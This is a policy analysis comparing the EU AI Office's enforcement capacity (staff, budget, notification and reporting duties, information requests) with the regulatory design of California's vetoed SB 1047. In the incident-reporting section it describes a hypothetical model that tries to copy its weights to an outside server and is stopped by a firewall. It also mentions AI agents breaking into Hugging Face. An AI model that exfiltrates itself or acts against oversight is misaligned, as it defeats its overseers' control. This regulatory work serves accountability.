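# Enforcement capacity of the EU AI Office and of the bodies California's SB 1047 would have created

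## The two laws and the bodies that enforce them

The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding tools and AI agents. It works under the AI Act, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024. In August 2024, the California Legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which covered the most expensive AI models. The bill would have relied on the state's Attorney General, private auditors and a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models for enforcement. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

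The AI Office has had powers to compel and to fine since 2 August 2026, and three weeks later it sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. SB 1047 never became law, so the Board of Frontier Models never had a member and no developer ever hired an auditor under the bill. Claims about how California would have enforced it therefore rest on its final text and, in places, on what later California law shows. Comparing the two can unfairly favor the bill, because only a working office can have vacancies or a backlog.

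### What the AI Act asks of developers

Both laws sort models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is a rough proxy for capability. In the EU, a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

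Any company that places such a model on the EU market under its own name is a "provider", wherever it is based. Providers must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

The Act imposes heavier duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, its class for the most capable models. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the version of July 2026, presumes that a model is in this class once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning from the Act's scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. Under the European Commission's *Article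 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may argue at the same time that the model is an exception.

The extra duties are in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. A provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on. Open-source models are not exempt from these duties. The European Commission notes in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary code they can use to show compliance. A provider that does not sign must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

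### Who enforces the Act, and since when

National authorities and the Commission share enforcement of the AI Act as a whole, which *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls a hybrid model. General-purpose models are the exception. The Act gives the Commission "exclusive powers" over the chapter on these models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). The Act's definitions treat every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission, so the two are legally the same body. The Office investigates, and the Commission makes the formal decisions.

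For a year, providers of general-purpose AI models had binding duties under the AI Act, but the AI Office could not force them to comply. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* sets 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Act as a whole applies. It brings the chapter on general-purpose models forward to 2 August 2025, but leaves the investigative powers and the article on fines for these providers at the general date. In the intervening year, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, informal exchanges with providers about their risk practices, and it still regards them as its first tool.

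A provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, so in December 2026 some models in daily use are still in their transition period. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the August 2026 start of enforcement, as the law firm WSGR noted the day after the powers took effect.

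### What SB 1047 asked of developers

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. The Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15, according to his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The Senate gave its final approval by 29 votes to 9, according to his office.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), placed duties on the developer of a "covered model". Until 2027, that meant a model whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, or a large fine-tune of one (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data). The developer had to guard against "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from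 a model that acted with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal in a person. Other harms of comparable gravity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

The bill would have required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and adopt a written risk plan, called a safety and security protocol, that included a testing procedure. Before using or releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill would have prohibited using or releasing the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From January 2026, the developer would also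 have had to hire a third-party auditor every year to check its compliance.

### How the bill lost its regulator

Early versions of SB 1047 would have created a specialised regulator. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the March 2024 draft, which would have set up a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology. The division would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, advised the Attorney General on possible violations, written safety standards and accredited the outside firms that would certify developers. Before training a model, a developer would have had to state under penalty of perjury whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities.

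By June the bill had moved the division to the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member Board of Frontier Models, and let it charge fees to cover its costs. This draft came closest to requiring approval before release. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using a covered model or making it available, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The final text requires an annual audit instead, and release does not depend on it.

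Amendments in August removed the division. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, attributes the removal to stakeholders who feared "excessive institutional overhead". The amendments moved three of the division's tasks to the Government Operations Agency: updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The board grew from five members to nine and would have approved the agency's regulations and guidance. Developers would have sent their compliance statements to the Attorney General instead of the division, and the Attorney General could have sought civil penalties from them only where a violation caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety.

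The final text names no office for three other tasks: reviewing the statements that developers file, advising the Attorney General on technical matters and accrediting auditors. Enforcement had always run through the Attorney General, as supporters could fairly point out, but earlier drafts had also given the Attorney General a technical adviser, which the Legislature removed without a replacement.

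Had Newsom signed the bill, the remaining bodies would have started slowly. The board would have had nine seats from 1 January 2026, and the agency's first regulations would have been due by 1 January 2027.

### The veto and what followed

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's scope. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. None of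 his reasons concerned the enforcement design, and the letter mentions the board only once, when describing the bill. The veto is therefore poor evidence on whether the Californian bodies would have worked.

Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53, a second Wiener bill that California enacted that year. SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold, a published risk plan, incident reports and whistleblower protections (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). It dropped the Board of Frontier Models, mandatory audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on using or releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

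### The two scopes side by side

| | AI Act | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Class of model | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Covered model |
| Training compute | Above 10^25 operations (a presumption the provider can contest) | Above 10^26 operations; from 2027, a figure set by the Government Operations Agency |
| Training cost | No condition | Above $100 million at average cloud prices |
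| Fine-tuned models | The modifier becomes a provider above one-third of the original training compute | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and above $10 million, until 2027 |
| Models below the line | The Commission can designate them | Outside the bill |
| Harm in view | Large-scale effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage from specified causes, or comparable harm |

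SB 1047's compute threshold was ten times the EU's. A model trained from scratch that met the Californian test would also fall in the European class if its developer offered it in the EU, but many models in the European class would have been too small for SB 1047.

The cost condition would have widened the gap over time. One hundred million dollars for 10^26 operations is $1 per 10^18 operations. Once cloud prices fell below that, the bill would no longer have covered a model just over the compute threshold, so the caseload of California's enforcers might have shrunk. The agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the $100 million, which would have risen with inflation. The EU AI Office, by contrast, faces a growing caseload under a fixed threshold. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were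 likely to pass 10^25 operations within months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising the threshold despite calls from experts and governments.

The two laws set nearly the same threshold for fine-tuning a base model trained with 10^26 operations. The European threshold is a third of the base model's training compute, here about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, which is close to the Californian figure. For a base model trained with ten times as much compute, the European threshold is also ten times higher, while the Californian one is unchanged.

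The AI Act covers a broader range of harms than SB 1047 would have. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons, cyber offence and loss of control among the risks, all of which SB 1047 would have reached in some form. It also lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which on their own would rarely amount to critical harm under SB 1047. The AI Office therefore has more kinds of risk to understand than California's Attorney General would have had, but the Attorney General would have had to show a court what "unreasonable risk" meant for a harm that had not yet happened.

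### External and internal deployment

Deployment means putting a model to use. It is external when the developer releases the model to others through an app, a paid service that other software can connect to, or a download. It is internal when the developer uses the model for more than training and testing, for instance to write the company's code.

SB 1047 covered both internal use and release. Its pre-use duties and its prohibition applied to using a model for any purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model or to legal compliance, so a developer could not have avoided them by using the model only internally.

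The AI Act's duties for a model depend on its "placing on the market", the first time a provider makes it available in the EU. The Commission's guidelines extend this to internal use that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) goes a little further, citing a recital, a passage in the Act's preamble, under which the exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. But that recital concerns a provider that has built the model into its own AI system and put the system on the market or into service, and a recital carries less legal weight than an article. The EU's authority over a model that its developer never releases is therefore less certain than California's would have been.

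### What an enforcer has to do

To stop a dangerous model, an enforcer has to get through several jobs, roughly in this order:

1. Hire people who can judge a developer's safety evidence.
2. Learn that the model exists.
3. Obtain the developer's documents about it.
4. Hear outside experts.
5. Test the model, or get an independent check of the developer's own tests.
6. Order the developer to hold back, restrict or withdraw it.
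7. Punish a breach.

An enforcement body can punish a developer after a model is deployed. To act before deployment, it has to complete every step, from learning of the model to ordering a stop, between the time the developer knows what it is building and the day it first puts the model to use. Neither law sets a minimum length for that interval.

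## Staff, money and technical skill

Enforcement depends on people who can read a developer's safety evidence and notice what is missing. The EU AI Office has about 40 people in the unit that does this for the most capable models. SB 1047's final text would have created no such unit in California. The closest official estimate of what the Attorney General would have needed is eight posts, and it comes from a later bill.

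### How many people work on frontier models

In mid-2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). Other counts of the safety unit are similar. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36 in late July, and the New York Times gave about 40 in September, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

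Many of the Office's staff do work other than supervising general-purpose models. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, of which four deal with research and robotics, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health. The other two are the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit. Together they had 71 people around the start of August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Subtracting the roughly 40 in AI Safety leaves roughly 30 in Regulation and Compliance, whose remit covers the AI Act more broadly. The number of people who supervise general-purpose models is therefore between about 40 and 71, which is at most about half the Office.

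The Office has grown quickly, but not as quickly as it planned. In December 2024 it had about 85 staff, of whom only about 30 worked on the AI Act (Voss 2024, *Getting serious about AI rules*). By September 2025 it had more than 125 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought the total to about 160, but months after the deadline Virkkunen still put it at "more than 140".

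### Why hiring was slow

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring technical staff. Transformer found job postings at the Office with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. Those are good salaries in academia and most other sectors, but technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said the EU's rigid pay scales leave it little room to raise an offer.

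The Commission also draws on a small pool of candidates. Its staff must be EU citizens, and Baneth described an unwritten political wish to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European technology think tank, said there are few European AI experts. Many move to the United States for higher pay or settle in cities with a larger AI industry than Brussels.

The hiring procedure also takes several months. Some candidates accept other jobs while they wait, according to Risto Uuk, head of EU policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

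Senior posts were also hard to fill. Applications for lead scientific adviser, who guides the Office's evaluation of models, closed in December 2024. Nine months later the Office still had neither an adviser nor a head of its safety unit, so both posts were empty when developers' duties under the Act took effect in August 2025. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at the University of Oxford, as its scientific adviser, in time for the start of enforcement in August 2026.

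The Office can attract good people. The first member of its safety unit, Jan Brauner, came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and others came from Google and the UK's AI Security Institute. But at least two of the Office's staff moved to the UK institute in 2025. With a unit of 40, each departure removes a noticeable share of what the Office knows about a given risk or developer.

### More duties for the same units

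In July 2026, while the Office was still recruiting, the Digital Omnibus made it the supervisor of two groups of AI systems, meaning finished products rather than the models inside them. The first group is systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's own chatbot. The second is systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, had warned in May that the added duties would worsen the staff shortage.

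In November 2025, the month it proposed the Omnibus, the Commission said it would hire 53 more people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision, according to MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. Politis reported that by August 2026 the Commission had advertised contract positions in the safety and compliance units and expected about 40 additional posts across the two during 2027. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people. Some of the new staff will have to supervise chatbots and platforms, so fewer than 40 will be added for frontier models.

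### How many would be enough

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has asked for the largest staff increase. In December 2024 he called the Office "massively understaffed" and wanted more than 200 people working on the AI rules within a year. Transformer describes his request as at least 200 for the compliance and safety units alone. In autumn 2026, after AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, he said that the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such fast changes and that enforcement was still below the level he wanted.

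The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. According to Christoph's summary, its report found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the Office's enforcement work. Christoph adds that the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, began with a larger staff and years of experience in competition cases, while the AI Office had to learn both the technology and the enforcement work.

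In an open letter of November 2026, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA give a more specific reason. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU needs people who can verify those claims, for example on compute use and evaluation results. This is a better argument than a headcount target because it identifies work that a small team has to skip. An official can read a developer's report in a few days, but repeating the evaluations takes engineers, equipment and time for each model.

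These figures come from advocates of strict enforcement, who have reason to set them high. But the New York Times also found, from more than 20 interviews, that limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement of the Act. It named fears about Europe's competitiveness as another cause, which more hiring would not remove.

The Commission has responded by recruiting and by pointing to the skills it already has. Virkkunen cited the safety unit's technical backgrounds and support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic had offered access to its Mythos model. ENISA can help with cyberattacks, but it has no expertise in biological weapons or loss of control. The planned staff of 111 would be 49 short of Pour Demain's figure, with three years left to close that gap, and 89 short of Voss's.

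### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK hired faster than the EU. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the capabilities and risks of AI, opened in 2023 and had around 250 people by August 2025. About 90 of them were technical staff, more than twice the number of people in the AI Office's entire safety unit a year later.

The British institute also had more money. It began with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office, according to figures from the Center for Future Generations that Transformer cites. The £100 million was a starting fund, so the two figures can't be used to compare annual budgets.

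Hiring rules explain part of the difference. The institute can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles and can pay more than the usual civil service rates. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said the government had deliberately freed it from much of the normal bureaucracy. Nationality restrictions, pay limits and bureaucracy slowed hiring at the AI Office, which suggests that a shortage of experts was only part of the problem and that the Commission could have hired faster under different rules.

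However, the institute had no AI law to enforce, so its researchers could spend their time on models. The AI Office has well over 100 responsibilities, and its decisions must hold up in court. The British example is therefore good evidence about recruitment but weak evidence of how many people enforcement needs.

### What California expected to pay

Only cost estimates exist for SB 1047. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) collects the bill's official analyses, including one considered by the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 7 August 2024, when the bill still contained the Frontier Model Division. The Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on the division and the board. The Department of Justice, headed by the Attorney General, might have needed between the high hundreds of thousands and the low millions of dollars a year.

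Later that month the Legislature removed the division from the bill, and the Assembly's analysts replaced both estimates with "unknown but potentially significant". The Senate's analysis of 28 August still included the estimate of $5 million to $10 million, although that was the cost of the removed division.

Two later estimates from the Department of Justice, described below, both work out at about $250,000 per post, including some spending on consultants. At that rate, $5 million to $10 million would have paid for 20 to 40 people, or fewer if the board and outside experts had taken a large share. The technical regulator that California considered and then gave up might therefore have been about as large as the AI Office's safety unit is today, with fewer models to supervise.

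The amendments also removed the division's power to charge fees. What remained would have depended on the state's General Fund, which faced a deficit of tens of billions of dollars over the following years. Hiring would have been hard even with the money. The state's Department of Technology told the Legislature that private employers often paid AI specialists two or three times as much as the state did, plus bonuses and shares. In its analysis, the committee expected the Government Operations Agency to face the same problem.

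Three later proposals can stand in for the missing estimate, although none of them describes SB 1047 itself.

The closest comparison to SB 1047 is SB 53 as it stood in July 2025, when it would have required developers to report serious safety incidents to the Attorney General, as SB 1047 would have done. According to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), the Department of Justice expected to need eight posts, for attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, at a cost of about $2 million a year including outside consultants. The department said it would need new money to cover this. The California Legislature later redirected the reports to the Office of Emergency Services, so the July estimate is a better match for SB 1047 than one for the final law would be. It may still be too low, because under SB 1047 the Attorney General would also have received developers'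 compliance statements and would have had to prove that a model posed an unreasonable risk, which SB 53 never required.

SB 69, another 2025 bill, aimed to build AI expertise in the Department of Justice. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69* (2025) gives the department's estimate of 28 posts and $7 million a year, again with outside consultants. The programme would have covered legal and policy questions about all kinds of AI, so only some of the 28 staff would have worked on frontier models.

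The most expensive of the three stand-ins is a proposed ballot initiative to create a California AI Safety Commission. The commission would review and certify companies' safety plans every year, and could delay some increases in a model's capabilities or issue emergency orders. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) puts its cost at tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees on the companies. That is at least twice the highest estimate for the Frontier Model Division. The commission would also deal with job losses, which SB 1047 did not cover, but it is the only regulator among the three proposals that could hold back a model.

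California could have assigned more people than the eight posts suggest. The state's proposed budget for 2026–27 gives the Department of Justice 6,093 positions (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026), and an Attorney General with an urgent case could have moved lawyers to it from other work. AI specialists would have been harder to find within the department. In the SB 69 estimate, the department wanted consultants to supply AI expertise even to its new AI staff.

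### Staff per developer

This calculation compares staff per developer under the two designs. It assumes that ten developers have models covered by both laws, that every post is filled and that staff divide their time equally among the developers. The California rows use the stand-in figure of eight posts for the Department of Justice. They leave out the board and the Government Operations Agency's remaining staff, whose number nobody estimated.

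| Enforcer | Staff | Staff per developer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, safety unit, mid-2026 | About 40 | 4 |
| AI Office, safety and compliance units, August 2026 | 71 | 7.1 |
| The same two units with the posts planned for 2027 | About 111 | 11.1 |
| SB 1047, final text | 8 | 0.8 |
| SB 1047 with the Frontier Model Division | 28 to 48 | 2.8 to 4.8 |

The figure of ten developers is an assumption, but changing it would alter every row in the same proportion. The AI Office's safety unit alone would still have five times as many people per developer as the body proposed in the final version of SB 1047.

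Assuming equal caseloads favours the EU, because the AI Act also covers developers whose models are too small for SB 1047. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the Code of Practice. This number is only a rough guide to the Office's caseload, since some signatories have no model with systemic risk and Meta, a large developer, did not sign. If the Office supervised 27 companies, the 71 people in the two units would amount to 2.6 per company, still about three times the Californian figure of 0.8. The Office would have to supervise about 89 developers before its ratio fell to that level.

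A ratio of four staff per developer is modest, allowing roughly one person for each of four major risks: weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. California's eight posts would have included legal secretaries and IT specialists but no AI researchers, so any technical judgement of a model would have had to come from consultants or the developer's own auditor.

### Whether auditors and contractors can fill the gap

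Supporters of SB 1047 could reply that the small public staff was deliberate, because private auditors paid by the developers would have done most of the checking. Auditing firms can pay market salaries and hire people of any nationality, so they avoid the two obstacles that slowed the AI Office most. The state would only have had to read the audit reports and sue when one revealed a serious breach.

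This reply is right about who does most of the checking, but someone in government still has to recognise a poor audit. The Attorney General could have demanded an unredacted report but would have had no technical adviser to interpret it. Audits were also due to start a year before the state's first auditing regulations, so lawyers could have received the first reports with no official standard for judging them.

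California's own figures also suggest that consultants are a poor replacement for staff. SB 1047 included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. For the August 2024 analysis, the Department of Technology estimated first-year spending of $6 million on consultants and $508,000 on two temporary employees. It relied on consultants because it expected trouble hiring, and it warned that they might cost even more if the state did not pay to train its own employees. In later years it planned to add 16 posts and halve its spending on consultants. A body judging the risks of AI models would do different work but have the same difficulty hiring AI specialists.

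The AI Office can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but Christoph notes that even fewer people are qualified for that work than for the Office's own. The Office is still deciding how to use these experts in "embedded evaluations", the most thorough kind of test. In these, outside evaluators work inside a company for an extended period, with access much like an employee's to its internal models, staff and documents. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to a workshop on the method in January 2027. It asks what qualifications such evaluators need, who could grade them, how long they should stay and how to settle disputes over the scope of their work.

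Office staff will have to answer those questions, choose the evaluators and decide whether their findings justify action against a developer. Contractors can reduce the number of testers the Office must employ, but each outside evaluation also takes time from the Office's own specialists. The safety unit has about 40 people, so it can supervise some of these evaluations. Under SB 1047's final text, a legal team with no technical staff of its own would have had to do that work.

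## Learning of a model and obtaining its documents

Under both laws, the enforcer learns of a new model mainly from the company that trains it. The AI Office should hear of a large model while it is still in training. If the developer has signed the Code of Practice, the Office should also receive the model's test results by the day of release or within three weeks afterward. California's Attorney General would have received a safety plan before training began, but might not have received an assessment of the finished model until 30 days after its first use.

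### What developers send the AI Office

The first document is the notification. The provider has two weeks to submit it, and that period can start as soon as the provider learns that the model will reach the compute threshold. Developers plan their computing needs before a large training run, so the deadline will often fall early in training or even before it. The European Commission likewise says that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

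A notification contains little about risk. According to the European Commission, it must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition for systemic risk, usually a compute figure. The provider does not have to give a release date or any test results. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a signatory first writes a safety and security framework, which describes how the whole company assesses and limits systemic risks. The framework sets out the levels of risk at which the company would add safeguards, and estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest level reached so far. The Code sets two deadlines for approving the framework inside the company: four weeks after the notification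 and two weeks before the model goes on the EU market. The company then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. Five business days normally take up one calendar week, so the Office should have the framework at least a week before release.

The model report covers a single model and is the document the Office most needs to judge a release. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a reprint of that part of the Code, lists what the report must contain. The provider must explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable, with what safety margin, and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The report must also include all evaluation results that bear on systemic risk, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, any available reports by outside evaluators, and a description of the provider's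 plans for the model over the next six months.

The report is not due until the model goes on the market. A provider may deliver it up to 15 business days later if the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and the provider submits an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the provider's reasons for accepting the risk and describe any major change in the wider risk landscape, but it can leave out the evaluation results. The Office might therefore not have the results supporting those reasons until three weeks after a release.

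Providers must update the report when something seriously weakens their case for accepting the risk. They must also send an update on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a more capable model will replace the current one within a month. A provider that deliberately changes a model must finish the updated report before releasing the change, but then has five business days to share the report with the Office.

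The chairs who led the chapter's drafting assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. If each had one leading model, the Office would receive 10 to 30 reports a year from the six-monthly updates alone.

Signatories must also report serious incidents. The deadline depends on the harm and runs from the day the provider learns of its model's involvement:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
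- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights

A reasonable suspicion that the model contributed to an incident is enough to trigger the duty to report it. The provider must then update its report at least every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

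### What developers would have sent California

SB 1047 had no separate notification, so the first sign of a new model would have been its safety and security protocol. The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) requires a developer to publish a redacted protocol and send a copy to the Attorney General before it begins to train a covered model. Read literally, this would have given the Attorney General the document before training started, at least as early as the EU's notification.

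That reading is not certain. The same list includes an annual review of the protocol and a duty to keep it for five years after the model is withdrawn. No developer could complete either before training, so a court might have concluded that only some items had to be finished by then. The bill also left unclear whether a developer's second model would have needed a new protocol. It required a "separate" one, but defined protocols as covering a developer's "covered models" in the plural. If one protocol could cover several models, the Attorney General might not have learned from it that a new training run had begun.

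After a material change to the protocol, the developer would have had 30 days to publish the new version and send it to the Attorney General.

The next document would have been the compliance statement, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The developer would have had to submit it within 30 days of first releasing the model or first using it for more than training and testing, and then once a year while the model stayed in use. In it, the developer would have had to assess what critical harms the model might cause and how far the protocol might fail to prevent them, and describe the testing behind these conclusions and how the signing officer had verified compliance.

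SB 1047's 30-day deadline would have been later than the EU's, but it would have covered some models that need no EU model report. For example, a developer that used a new model only to write its own code would have had to send California a statement, whereas the EU model report is due only when the model goes on the market.

The Attorney General would also have received a redacted copy of each yearly audit report. The bill did not link the audit to a release date, so a model could have been in use for months before an auditor looked at it.

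SB 1047 would have required incident reports sooner than Europe's rules do, except for damage to critical infrastructure. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it, or of facts that gave them reason to believe it had occurred. The bill also defined incidents differently, as events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if no one was harmed. The event had to involve theft or escape of the model's weights, a critical failure of the developer's controls, unauthorised use, or a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested.

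Suppose a model under test tries to copy its weights to an outside server and a firewall stops it. Under the Code of Practice, this is probably a "near miss", a serious incident that could have happened but did not. The provider has to consider near misses in its own risk assessment, but it has to report them only as background to an actual incident. Under SB 1047, the developer would probably have had to report the attempt within three days. The EU requires reports of single deaths and serious mental harm, which California would have left out unless they pointed to a critical harm. The Californian definition was more useful for an enforcer that wants to act before a disaster.

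### Employees, customers and computing clusters

An enforcer can get some information without the developer's cooperation. By the time its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office had launched a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers of AI systems or models, according to the European Commission. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can report its provider through a second channel. Anyone can complain through a third, but only about the AI systems that the Office supervises. The Office promises to keep all these reports confidential.

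In July 2025, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter called for a whistleblower channel that offers the same rights as the channels EU countries run, including set response times and a way to communicate anonymously. They considered existing legal protection for whistleblowers too limited.

SB 1047's protections were broader in one respect. The European tool is for reporting possible violations of the Act. In California, an employee who had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm could have gone to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, even if the company had broken no law and even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to apply. "Employee" included contractors, company officers and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. The Attorney General could have published a complaint, with confidential and dangerous details removed,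 if doing so served the public interest.

The bill would also have given the Attorney General a source of information other than the developers. It would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, record how the customer paid, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and log the internet addresses the customer used. The companies would have had to keep these records for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request.

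The bill counted a cluster as large if it could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 12 days, so a cluster below the limit could also have trained a covered model by running for longer. A bigger gap is that the duty covered only customers. If a developer trained on its own cluster, there would have been no customer, and so no outside record to compare with the developer's claims.

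### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office can ask for more than developers send it. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission request the documentation that a provider must keep under the Act and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Signatories of the Code should already have much of this material, because they must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release and be able to show how they made their key decisions about risk. For general-purpose models more widely, the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that signatories must give the Office their latest technical documentation by the deadline the Office sets.

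Before requesting information, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, but it does not have to. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. Only the provider has to answer, so the Commission cannot use Article 91 to demand records from the cloud company that hosted the training. A lawyer may reply on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

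The Commission first used this power in August 2026, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler notes that the Office titled these letters "Simple request for information". EU competition law uses the same term. Under that law, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. The Commission must adopt a formal decision to make an answer compulsory.

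Article 91 of the AI Act obliges a provider to supply what the European Commission requests, and does not distinguish between simple requests and formal decisions. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request or answers it with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The fine can be up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On this wording, a simple request is as binding as a formal decision, but a provider fined for ignoring a simple request could contest that reading before the Court of Justice of the EU.

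The Act sets no standard deadline for answering a request. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission sets one for each request, weighing the provider's right to be heard against the need for speed. The period starts on the next working day. A provider can ask for more time before the deadline passes, and the Commission must then consider whether the delay would harm its investigation.

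The same regulation makes it harder to meet a deadline by sending defective documents. A document counts as received on the day the Commission acknowledges it, and a file that is unusable or has an unverifiable signature does not count, although the sender gets a chance to correct the problem. The Commission can also arrange to receive information in close to real time through a direct software connection. It can do all this before it opens formal proceedings, so it can question a provider without first building a case against it.

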